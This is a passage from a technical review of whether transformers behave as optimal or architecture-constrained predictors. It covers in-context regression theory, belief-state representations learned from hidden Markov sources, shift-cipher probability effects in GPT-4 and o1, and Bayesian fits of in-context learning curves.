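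To measure memorising, Lu and colleagues compare the loss on new tasks with the loss on the training tasks. With long contexts, plentiful data and little noise, the gap is about $1 - D/d$ when the number of training tasks $D$ is smaller than the dimension $d$, and zero otherwise. For vectors of 100 numbers, a layer trained on 50 tasks would have a gap of about 0.5, half the variance of the outputs, and one trained on more than 100 would do equally well on training and new tasks. The memorising predictor has a substantial gap unless the number of training tasks is exponentially large in $d$.

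The one-dimensional formula for $\eta$ suggests why the layer generalises so early. The tasks affect the formula only through the average of $w^2$. If the only training tasks are $+1$ and $-1$, that average is 1, as it is for normally distributed tasks, so the best layer is the same in both cases. Given ten average examples of a task with $w = 3$, this layer estimates about 2.4, whereas the memorising predictor cannot go above 1. In higher dimensions, a few training tasks leave some directions empty, which a layer can exploit by ignoring them. Once the tasks fill every direction, the layer has little left to memorise.

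This also determines how such a network behaves after very long training. As Cagnetta and Christensen point out, the linear model cannot represent the memorising predictor exactly, so Lu and colleagues saw no late return to it as the data increased. Explaining this does not require weighing fit against simplicity. In the one-dimensional case above, a layer trained indefinitely on two tasks would keep generalising because it cannot memorise them.

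The same explanation may not apply to the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found. These grow in proportion to the length of the vectors, like the threshold in the theory, but they amount to roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension instead of one. Raventós and colleagues also defined their threshold by the effect of extra training data, not by the gap between new and old tasks. Their networks matched the memorising predictor when there were few tasks, so the networks could express it in those cases. It is unknown whether they could have stored 32,768 tasks.

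Lu and colleagues found a similar transition in a small nonlinear transformer with softmax attention. The gap approached zero when there were somewhat fewer tasks than dimensions. This supports the idea that the theory's scaling holds beyond linear attention, but the explanation cannot be exactly the same, since a nonlinear network can express more than a linear layer.

With a finite training set, even a layer trained until it fits its data perfectly can be far from the constrained optimum. Let $\tau$ be the number of training sequences divided by $d^2$. For unlimited tasks and very long contexts, the theory gives a loss of

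$$\frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau - 1}$$

when $\tau$ is above 1, where $\rho$ is the noise variance and also the lowest possible loss. If $\rho = 0.01$, the loss is 0.02 at $\tau = 2$ and 0.11 at $\tau = 1.1$, and it grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches 1. At that point the layer has just enough weights to fit every training output, noise included. Below it, the loss is $1 - \tau + \rho/(1 - \tau)$, which is only about 0.52 at $\tau = 0.5$. More data can therefore make the layer worse before making it better. These figures describe the failure of training on too little data, since the expressible class is the same throughout.

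### Other tasks and deeper networks

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, with different variances in training and testing. Adding training tasks improves performance when test tasks lie mainly in directions in which the training tasks varied a lot. It can make performance worse when test tasks lie in directions in which the training tasks varied little, presumably because the layer learns more accurately that those directions rarely matter. A measure of alignment between training and test tasks, derived from the linear model, also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers.

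Letey and colleagues also report that training on the test distribution is not always the best way to prepare for it. The constrained optimum for the test distribution has, by definition, the lowest expected loss on it of any predictor in the class, so any advantage of training on something else must come from the limited supply of training data. When data is limited, training on a different set of tasks can bring the layer closer to that optimum.

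Changing the architecture changes the optimum even if the task stays the same. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports that softmax attention has a lower minimal loss than linear attention on a problem where the answer depends on a single item in the input. In linear regression, the difference disappears as contexts get longer because both kinds of layer approach the lowest possible loss, according to *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025). But *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that, on a task that combines several kinds of data, no single layer of either kind matches the best predictor even with an unlimited context.

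Additional layers can remove some of these limits. Ahn and colleagues show that, with suitable weights, a stack of linear-attention layers takes one gradient step per layer. In the one-dimensional example, if every layer takes a step of size $1/12.25$ and the sum of squared inputs is 6, the estimate rises from 0.49 after one layer to 0.74 after two and above 0.99 after eight. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a similar result for softmax attention in long contexts, and a stack of eight layers with chosen weights closely matched eight gradient steps.

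The same depth could worsen performance on unfamiliar inputs. When the inputs are twice as large and their squares sum to 40, every step overshoots by more than the previous one. The estimate is 3.27 after one layer, about $-4$ after two and about $-690$ after eight, although the true task is still 1. An optimal stack would use different step sizes, so these numbers don't predict how trained networks behave. But they show why a deeper network that matches ridge more closely on training data won't necessarily match it elsewhere.

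### Can the benchmark excuse any failure?

The single layer that multiplies answers by four is faultless when judged against the best predictor its architecture can express. A critic could object that we can use the constrained optimum to excuse any failure. If a network performs badly, we can remove the better predictors from the class and call the network the best of those that remain. In the extreme case, the class contains only the trained network, which is then optimal by definition. Every network would be optimal in this sense, so calling one optimal would explain nothing about it.

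Less extreme versions are easier to miss, such as limiting the class to the predictors that gradient descent can reach from particular starting weights in a particular number of steps. With zero steps, an untrained network is optimal. If the number of steps, the batches and the random seed all match the real run, the class again contains only the trained network.

The reply is that the architecture must determine the class. Russell and Subramanian define it as all the programs that a given machine can run, whether or not anyone has found them, and the corresponding class for a network contains every setting of its weights. A network can then fail to be optimal. For one-dimensional tasks and contexts of ten examples, the average squared error was about 0.03 for ridge and 0.18 for the best layer. If a trained layer had an error of 0.25, we would attribute 0.15 of it to the architecture and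 0.07 to training:

$$0.25 = \underbrace{0.03}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{architecture}} + \underbrace{0.07}_{\text{training}}.$$

If we narrowed the class to the trained layer, we would attribute the 0.07 to the architecture, even though other weights would have done better.

This reply works well for a single layer of linear attention. The class is known before training, the optimum has a formula, and the formula predicts errors on rescaled inputs without anyone having to observe them first. The reply works less well when theorists restrict the class to make the mathematics manageable. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues found the optimum only after setting many of the weights to zero and requiring the others to form symmetric matrices. For deeper stacks, they found settings at which the loss is flat but did not prove that no other setting has a lower loss. In an experiment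 with three layers, training did lead to weights of the predicted form, with a loss close to zero. This suggests that the restriction was harmless, but the evidence comes from the experiment rather than the architecture.

The class of functions a large network can express often contains an excellent approximation to the unrestricted optimum, in which case the constraint explains very little. The network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs then depends on which of many good predictors training selects, for example through its simplicity bias. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that limits could still matter in large language models, because these models must perform many tasks at once and may have little capacity for each. The best predictor for one task would then depend on all the other tasks competing for the same weights and on how often each occurs in training.

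## Exact and constrained belief updating in transformers

The errors of a single layer of linear attention appear directly in its output. Most networks have later parts that can correct earlier errors, so an architecture's limits may change how a network arrives at its forecast without changing the forecast. The clearest evidence of this comes from data sources whose hidden state changes over time.

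### Hidden states and belief states

Suppose someone has two coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and switches coins with probability 0.1 before each toss. We see the tosses but not the switches. This is a hidden Markov process, in which the visible symbols depend on a hidden state (here the coin in use) whose next value depends only on its current value.

The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far. Let $b$ be the probability that the last toss used the 0.8 coin. Allowing for a switch, the probability that the next toss uses it is $m = 0.9b + 0.1(1-b)$. If that toss lands heads, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

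$$b' = \frac{0.8m}{0.8m + 0.2(1-m)}.$$

Before the first toss, $m$ is 0.5. One head raises the belief to 0.80 and a second raises it to 0.92. A head followed by a tail gives 0.42, and a tail followed by a head gives 0.58. The order matters because recent tosses are better evidence about the current coin.

For any number of states, write the belief as a row of probabilities $\eta$. Let $T^{(z)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and produces the symbol $z$. The exact update is

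$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing $z$. The belief also determines the optimal forecast. After two heads, for example, the next toss lands heads with probability 0.70.

### Belief states in a transformer's activations

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained transformers represent belief states. Its main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. Each state produces its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

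A belief about three states is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Applying the exact update to every possible sequence gives a fractal pattern of points, with similar shapes at smaller and smaller scales. The pattern depends only on the source, so one can calculate it without training a network.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer. They then used linear regression to find the combinations of activations that best matched the exact beliefs. These combinations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02. To check that the regression had not created the pattern, they fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and found a similar error on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression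 put every point near the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, however, the belief is a linear function of the next-letter probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would contain the same triangle.

A second source avoids this problem. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The first bit does not help predict the second, but a predictor must remember it to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations of different contexts closely followed the distances between exact beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), and followed the distances between next-bit forecasts much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had therefore kept information that it needed only for later forecasts. This information was spread across several layers, and the final layer alone did not represent the beliefs well. Shai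 and colleagues say they did not test whether the network has a circuit that updates beliefs.

### Turning a recursion into a sum

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a transformer could do the updating. The exact rule is recursive, because each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention combines all the earlier symbols in parallel, and when the first attention layer runs, each position holds only its own symbol, not a belief. At position $d$, one attention head adds

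$$c_d = \sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s.$$

The value vector $v_s$ is what position $s$ contributes, and the softmax keeps the attention weights $A_{d,s}$ positive.

The constrained update treats each symbol as if it were the only one seen. Let $\pi$ be the probabilities of the states before any symbol appears, and $T$ the matrix of moves between states, whatever the symbol. Seeing only $z_s$ would change the belief about the state at position $s$ from $\pi$ to $\pi T^{(z_s)}/(\pi T^{(z_s)}\mathbf{1})$. Multiplying by $T$ once for each later step carries this forward to position $d$. Subtracting $\pi$ leaves the change due to that symbol, and adding up the changes gives the constrained belief:

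$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( \frac{\pi T^{(z_s)}}{\pi T^{(z_s)} \mathbf{1}}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi \right).$$

If Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, any departure from $\pi$ shrinks by a factor $\zeta = 1 - 3x$ at each step. The equation becomes

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \zeta^{\,d-s}\, u(z_s),$$

where $u(z)$ is the change in belief that the letter $z$ alone would cause immediately. Attention can compute this sum, with the letter determining the vector and the distance determining its weight.

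For the two coins, the factor is 0.8, and a toss raises or lowers the belief by 0.3. The exact and constrained beliefs in the 0.8 coin are as follows.

| Tosses | Exact | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Heads, tails | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Heads, heads | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 0.95 | 1.23 |

Under the exact rule, a second head changes the belief less than the first because the 0.8 coin is already likely. The constrained rule adds the full effect of every head, however likely the coin already is, so its result can exceed 1 and is not always a probability.

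The constrained rule is not the constrained optimum either. It is a hypothesis about what attention computes, and Piotrowski and colleagues did not derive it by minimising a loss. After two tosses, the rule changes the belief by 0.30 for the latest toss and 0.24 for the earlier one, but a sum with changes of about 0.25 and 0.17 would give the exact belief in all four possible contexts.

### Comparing both rules with trained networks

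Piotrowski's team trained a separate one-layer transformer on Mess3 for each combination of $x$ and $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that a state produces its own letter. Each network had one or two attention heads, followed by a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. They recorded the activations for every sequence of up to ten letters.

The constrained rule implies how the parts of the network should relate to one another. The attention weight on an earlier letter should be multiplied by a factor $\zeta$ with each further position, where $\zeta = 0.55$ for $x = 0.15$. Value vectors for the same letter should be parallel, and their lengths should compensate for differences in attention. For example, the second position gave the first letter unusually high weight, and that letter's value vector was correspondingly short.

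| What they measured | Exact rule | Constrained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | No prediction | Close match |
| Value vectors | No prediction | Close match in direction and length |
| Vectors entering the attention layer | No prediction | Match, except at the first two positions |
| Activations after attention | Clearly different pattern | Close match for $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Final activations | Close match | Clearly different pattern |

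At the first two positions, the vectors entering the layer lay along the predicted lines but pointed in the opposite direction to the one predicted, which Piotrowski and colleagues cannot yet explain. They compared the fractal patterns mainly by eye. For $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the two main directions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the activations after attention and 77 per cent in the final layer, so the activations contained more than a position in the triangle.

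The match after attention gradually worsened as $\alpha$ moved outside the middle range. The original Mess3 experiment used $\alpha = 0.85$, well outside that range. The two rules differ greatly with those settings. After ten identical letters, the exact belief in the matching state is 0.99, while the constrained value is 3.1.

Piotrowski and colleagues write in their introduction that they derived the constrained patterns from first principles, but their account of the work shows that they examined the network's attention heads first. They found that the weights decayed roughly as $(1-3x)^n$, where $n$ is the distance to the earlier letter. Encouraged by this, they assumed that attention computes the constrained update and derived the more detailed relations from that assumption. The decay is therefore weak evidence that attention computes this update. The relations between attention weights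 and vector lengths are better evidence, because $x$ fixes $\zeta$ and leaves no decay rate to adjust. Piotrowski and colleagues do not say which of these relations they had noticed before deriving them.

### When the outputs differ

The two rules describe different stages of the same network. Attention produces roughly the constrained pattern, and the feed-forward part transforms it into roughly the exact one. This can work as long as contexts that need different forecasts remain distinguishable after attention. Because the final activations determine the forecasts, the constrained rule would imply worse forecasts than the exact rule only if the network used attention's sum without correcting it.

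The architecture affects the forecasts when $x$ is above one third. The source then tends to leave its current state, so a letter seen one step earlier is evidence against the state that usually produces it. The factor $\zeta$ is negative, and for $x = 0.5$ the weights in the sum are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. A single head cannot produce these alternating signs because attention weights are never negative. In the experiments, single-head networks had a distorted final pattern and made worse forecasts. With two heads, the value vectors pointed in opposite directions, so one head supplied the positive terms and the other the negative ones. The final pattern again matched the exact beliefs.

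Even a network with good forecasts may not converge to the exact beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on the original Mess3 source for 100 million steps, a hundred times longer than Shai and colleagues did. The error in the beliefs recovered from its final layer fell for tens of millions of steps, then rose and began to level off. The network may be approaching a representation close to the exact beliefs that its architecture can express. However, this was a single run, and a simple model of such convergence did not fit the measurements quantitatively.

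### Mixtures and combined sources

If each sequence comes from one of several hidden Markov sources, the belief has to cover both which source is active and what state that source is in. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow et al., 2025) derives the optimal loss at each position for such mixtures and compares it with the loss of trained transformers. In the paper's simplest mixtures, the sources are coins with different biases.

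In one of their results, the optimal forecast gets worse before it improves. Suppose the coins have heads probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the current coin is fair. The initial forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, but one head moves it to 0.58, and it settles near 0.5 again only after more tosses. The transformers' losses followed the calculated curves, including the initial rise. These experiments test only the networks' outputs, so they don't show how the networks reach their forecasts.

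In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five sources at once and combined their symbols into one of 432 possible tokens. A predictor can track the sources jointly, which requires 242 dimensions, or separately, which requires 10. When the sources are independent, both methods give identical forecasts, but they can be distinguished by the number of dimensions the network's activations occupy. In a trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in activations, where the predicted number was 10 for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking.

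They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes tracking each source separately less accurate. A token that is implausible for one source was probably random, so it is also weaker evidence about the others, but separate beliefs cannot represent this connection. The networks still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With 20 per cent random tokens they stayed near ten, and with more noise they later expanded. So early in training, the networks resembled the less accurate predictor, much as some regression networks resembled ridge regression before they memorised their tasks.

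### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks carry a memory from one symbol to the next, so they don't have to turn the recursion into a sum. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found the same belief patterns in transformers and in recurrent networks, including LSTMs. The activations matched exact beliefs better than they matched an approximation based on the last three symbols. Untrained networks matched the exact beliefs poorly, so training produced the pattern.

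The evidence on LSTMs is mixed, though. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that an LSTM failed to carry beliefs forward on a source with five hidden states. It also reports that Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture that uses the input to select what to keep, succeeded. Mamba's final activations formed five clusters, one for each state, but accounted for only 40 per cent of the variation in how uncertain the exact belief was.

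Recurrent networks have different limits. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) considers binary sources in which the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols and the probabilities are new in every sequence. To compute the optimal forecast with finite numerical precision, a recurrent network needs memory that grows at least in proportion to $2^k$, while a known three-layer transformer design needs width that grows only in proportion to $k$. A constrained account of a recurrent network would therefore need to start from its limited memory rather than from attention.

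### Changing a belief to see whether the forecast follows

Finding beliefs in a network's activations does not show that the network uses them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested this with six publicly available language models. They gave the models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov sources, most of them newly designed, and left the weights unchanged. (*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) takes another approach, training transformers on ordinary-looking text with a hidden Markov variable planted in it, and also finds belief patterns.)

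The forecasts alone were ambiguous. Those of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. But linear regression recovered the exact beliefs from the models' activations, with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of sources, the activations matched the beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities did.

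Balcells and colleagues then altered the activations to represent a different belief. The forecasts moved towards those implied by the new belief, whereas inserting an unrelated belief did not produce the same forecasts. This is good evidence that something in those directions affects the output, but weaker evidence that the models use the full belief, because part of every belief is the next-symbol forecast itself. When the researchers changed only the rest of the belief, later layers reflected the change, but the researchers have not established whether this change affects later forecasts.

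Exact and constrained updating can therefore produce the same answer through different computations, and the difference could still matter for unusual sequences. With the two coins, a long run of heads takes the exact belief to about 0.96 and the constrained sum to 2. A network that computes the sum must correct such large values in its feed-forward part, but they are rare in training. Its forecasts might therefore fail on long runs even if they are nearly optimal on typical sequences. Piotrowski and colleagues examined sequences of at most ten letters, so their experiments do not test this.

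## Language models, whose task distribution can only be estimated

Balcells and colleagues built the sources themselves when they tested publicly available language models, so they could calculate the exact beliefs. Nobody can do this for the text such models train on, because no formula gives the probability of a web page or lists the tasks people carry out on the web. But we can estimate which kinds of text are common and use this to predict where a model will make mistakes.

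In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Like Anderson, they start from a system's goal (predicting the next word), its environment (web text) and its computational limits (those of a neural network). They leave out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, because the next-word phase is much longer.

They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. These predictions cover tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should make no difference.

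### Why probability matters when only one answer is right

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". For a decoder, the prior is the probability of each possible answer, and the likelihood is the probability of the coded text given that answer.

Only one answer could have produced "bjy", so the likelihood of every other answer is zero, and the prior has no effect. But a network learns the likelihood only approximately. Suppose it is decoding "a bridge of their bjy" and estimates that "own" is a thousand times less likely than "owl" to produce "bjy". If "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl" there before the code is considered, the odds are ten to one in favour of "own", the wrong word. If the network had learned the cipher well enough to estimate that "own" was a million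 times less likely to produce "bjy", the odds would be a hundred to one in favour of "owl". GPT-4 did write "own" in a sentence like this. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

The frequency of a task affects how much improving on it reduces the average training loss. In web text, rot-13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2, so the same improvement on each would reduce the loss about 60 times as much for rot-13. The probability of the input matters most when a model has to remember something about that input. For example, in one test GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 per cent of the least mentioned.

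### The shift-cipher experiments

For the main test, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with grammatical but unlikely ones of the same length, and an even less probable set by shuffling the words of those sentences. Every prompt included the shift and a decoded example.

| What they varied | GPT-4, more probable case | GPT-4, less probable case |
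|---|---|---|
| Task: decoding rot-13 or rot-2 | 51% | 2% |
| Output: decoding ordinary or shuffled sentences | 51% | 13% |
| Input: encoding ordinary or shuffled sentences | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and below 3 per cent on each of the other 22. It scored 82 per cent on a shift of 1 and 76 per cent on a shift of 3, though a shift of 2 is no harder. GPT-3.5 managed only a shift of 13 (rot-13), on which it scored 21 per cent.

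The wrong answers also fit the Bayesian account. In another test, the researchers replaced one word in each sentence with a similar but implausible one, as with "owl". Both models produced the more plausible word more often than the correct one. On rot-10, where GPT-4 could barely decode the text, it sometimes wrote famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. We would expect this if the likelihood carried little information and the prior dominated.

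Other errors show that a word's overall frequency is the wrong prior. When decoding rot-2, GPT-4 once wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", even though "decision" is a much more common word. The prompt was about ciphers, so the relevant prior is the probability of the answer given everything else in the prompt.

The sorting experiment is particularly informative because it includes a case where frequency should make little difference. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80 per cent of the time in alphabetical order and 32 per cent in reverse. For numbers, texts mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending. If reversing an order were hard in itself, GPT-4 should have scored much lower on descending numbers too.

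The evidence for an effect of input probability is weaker. The effect was clear on birthdays and small on encoding rot-13, but in two of the four counting tests the models did slightly better on the less probable inputs.

### Failures of decoding or consequences of training

Someone who wants a decoder for shift ciphers will judge GPT-4 relative to a distribution in which every shift and every sentence counts equally. The best solution for that distribution is a short algorithm that is always right, so each mistake is a failure. If the reference distribution is web text instead, there is reason to expect those mistakes, because most of them occur on ciphers and sentences that contribute almost nothing to the training loss.

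But the mistakes are not optimal even relative to web text. An ideal predictor of web text would also decode rot-2 correctly wherever the text contains enough evidence that a correct decoding comes next. To predict errors, McCoy and colleagues must also assume that the network has learned the likelihood imperfectly. Their reference is therefore closer to a constrained optimum, or to what a learner could achieve with a finite corpus, than to the exact posterior predictive. They can use it to predict which cases will be harder, but not the error rate in any of them.

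The choice of reference also affects which tests people think to run. To check whether a model can decode rot-13, an engineer would naturally encode many ordinary sentences and count the correct answers. McCoy and colleagues point out that this test would miss the effect of sentence probability, because ordinary samples contain few improbable sentences. They still recommend testing for what users want, while considering how training might make a model fall short of it.

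### Whether the effect shrinks in newer models

Better prompts raise accuracy, but models still do better when the answer is a more probable string. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked models to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, writing out each step. GPT-4's accuracy had been zero on most shifts, and this prompt raised its average across shifts to 32 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 26 per cent for nonsense words such as "xcbrouw" to 70 per cent for words such as "shrines". Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

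When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 solved the same problems almost perfectly, so a basic inability to shift symbols does not explain its errors with letters. Text frequency doesn't fully explain them either. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew but rose again from 20 to 25, as if the model took the shorter way round the alphabet. Accuracy also peaked at 13, as the frequency of rot-13 in text would suggest, even though that shift takes the most steps when the model can go either way.

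A model with a different training objective provides a stronger test. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve problems through long chains of reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version, o1-preview, and found that the effect of task frequency shrank considerably. On the original tests, the model did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, including shift ciphers and sorting.

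Part of that improvement may have come from the tests being too easy. On harder lists, where every word began with the letter i, o1 again sorted better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With improbable sentences, it decoded rot-13 better than rot-12. The amount of hidden reasoning also differed on some tasks. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100 per cent using first letters and 99.9 per cent using second letters, but it needed far more reasoning for the second letters. On three of the five tasks, though, it used almost the same amount for both versions.

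The effect of output probability did not clearly shrink. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The gap was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4 in the original experiment, although o1 was much more accurate overall. McCoy and colleagues consider both results consistent with their approach, because o1 was trained to reason and probably also to predict text. But they had also thought that training for reasoning might remove the effects, so this experiment is a weaker test of the approach than the first.

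*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method of generating better instructions on both ordinary and reasoning models. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. It also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini with little reasoning allowed. A better prompt can therefore remove some of the disadvantage of rare tasks. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026, which may decode so reliably that only much harder tests would reveal an effect.

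### Using one language model to measure text for another

Researchers usually estimate the probability of a sentence with another language model. GPT-2, for example, assigns each token a probability given the preceding text, and the logarithms of these probabilities sum to the sentence's log-probability. For single words, Prabhakar and colleagues took the log-probability of the sentence 'The word is "shrines"' and subtracted that of its opening, 'The word is "'. The difference is the log-probability of the word and its closing quotation mark given that opening, so a different opening could give a different estimate.

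This method risks circularity. GPT-2 approximates the distribution of its training text, and its errors may resemble GPT-4's, since both are transformers trained to predict text. If transformers find certain strings hard for reasons unrelated to their frequency, GPT-2 would give those strings low probabilities and GPT-4 would decode them badly. A weakness common to both networks would then look like an effect of the strings' frequency in web text.

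In the sentence experiments, a shuffled sentence is rarer than a grammatical one on any reasonable estimate, so the order of the conditions doesn't depend on GPT-2. The choice of estimate matters more for claims about how much accuracy changes with each unit of log-probability.

Counting occurrences in a corpus avoids using a second network. McCoy and colleagues asked models to count the words in lists of up to 100 words, and counted how often each number appeared in C4, a large public collection of web text. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.70 with its size. Errors in GPT-2 are unlikely to have produced that result.

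A public corpus may differ from the one a model was trained on, and outside researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data. In C4, a public corpus, rot-13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of online forums, where rot-13 is popular, and explanatory texts, which more often use the other two. This is plausible, but it revises the reference distribution after the results are known, so it needs independent evidence.

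The models also differ. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, but every model favoured some answers. The two Gemma models concentrated on a few shifts, mostly small ones, while Llama 3.2's preferences were spread more widely. These preferences don't measure decoding accuracy, and they might only reflect a bias toward certain numbers. Still, they are a reason to doubt that one corpus can supply the right prior for every model.

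### Bayesian learning curves for in-context learning

Another approach fits the prior to a model's behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived how an ideal Bayesian's accuracy should rise as its context fills with examples of a task. In the two-task case, let $\rho_+$ be the prior probability of the correct task and $\rho_-$ that of the alternative. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probabilities that the two tasks give to a correct example. After $n$ examples, the predicted probability of the next one is

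$$\frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}}.$$

The coefficient $K$ lets an example count as more or less than a single update. With $K = 1$, this is the posterior predictive for coins when every toss so far has landed heads. For the 0.3 and 0.6 coins, it gives the following forecasts.

| Heads so far | Fair bag | Bag with nine 0.3 draws in ten |
|---|---|---|
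| 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An unfavourable prior delays learning but doesn't change where it ends.

To use this formula for a real language model, one has to assume a finite set of tasks, although nobody knows which tasks the model distinguishes. Arora and colleagues include only the tasks they are modelling, and treat all examples of a task as identical. They choose the prior, the example probabilities and $K$ together to fit the learning curves, rather than estimating the prior from text.

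Very different priors can fit almost equally well. The fair-bag column corresponds to $\rho_+ = 1/2$, $P_- = 0.3$ and $K = 1$. If we choose $\rho_+ = 2/3$, $P_- = 0.15$ and $K = 0.4$ instead, the forecasts change by at most 0.006, which would be very hard to detect in noisy data. Fitting several tasks at once with a shared prior, as Arora and colleagues do, constrains the prior more but doesn't guarantee that the fitted prior is correct.

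The researchers tested the method on small transformers trained on text from five equally common hidden Markov sources. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and became more equal with longer examples. When the researchers fitted only the first 5 per cent of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an average relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three non-Bayesian formulas. This is good evidence that the formula can recover a prior when the set of tasks is known.

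For seven Gemma and Llama models on reasoning, personality and safety tests, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163. This was slightly worse than the 0.160 of a logistic curve in the logarithm of $n$, and not significantly different from the errors of the other two formulas. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but that they have not proved the models are Bayesian. A test that required no prior would be more decisive.

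They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The fitted prior for harmful behaviour was lower after training, but enough harmful examples in the context still brought the behaviour back. They infer that instruction training mainly changes the prior and leaves the model's knowledge of each task intact. This inference is less secure than the observation that the behaviour returns, because it depends on the fitted formula, and other formulas fit the curves equally well.

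## Whether the reference is chosen after the behaviour is seen

Arora and colleagues fitted the prior for each language model to the same learning curves that the prior was supposed to explain. McCoy and colleagues suggested a different mix of training text for GPT-4 after seeing that it decoded rot-1 and rot-3 better than rot-13. Choices like these invite the charge that normative explanations of networks are empty. The charge has four premises:

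1. Calling a network's behaviour optimal requires a reference distribution.
2. Whatever the behaviour is, some reference distribution makes it optimal.
3. Researchers choose the reference after seeing the behaviour.
4. An explanation that would have been available whatever the network did explains nothing about what it did.

A network's solution can be optimal only relative to a reference distribution. If any distribution is allowed, there is always one that makes the observed behaviour optimal. Whether researchers choose the reference after seeing the behaviour varies between studies. If they do, and use it to explain only that behaviour, the explanation is untested. But they can test it on new behaviour that they did not use to choose the reference.

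### Every predictor is optimal for some distribution

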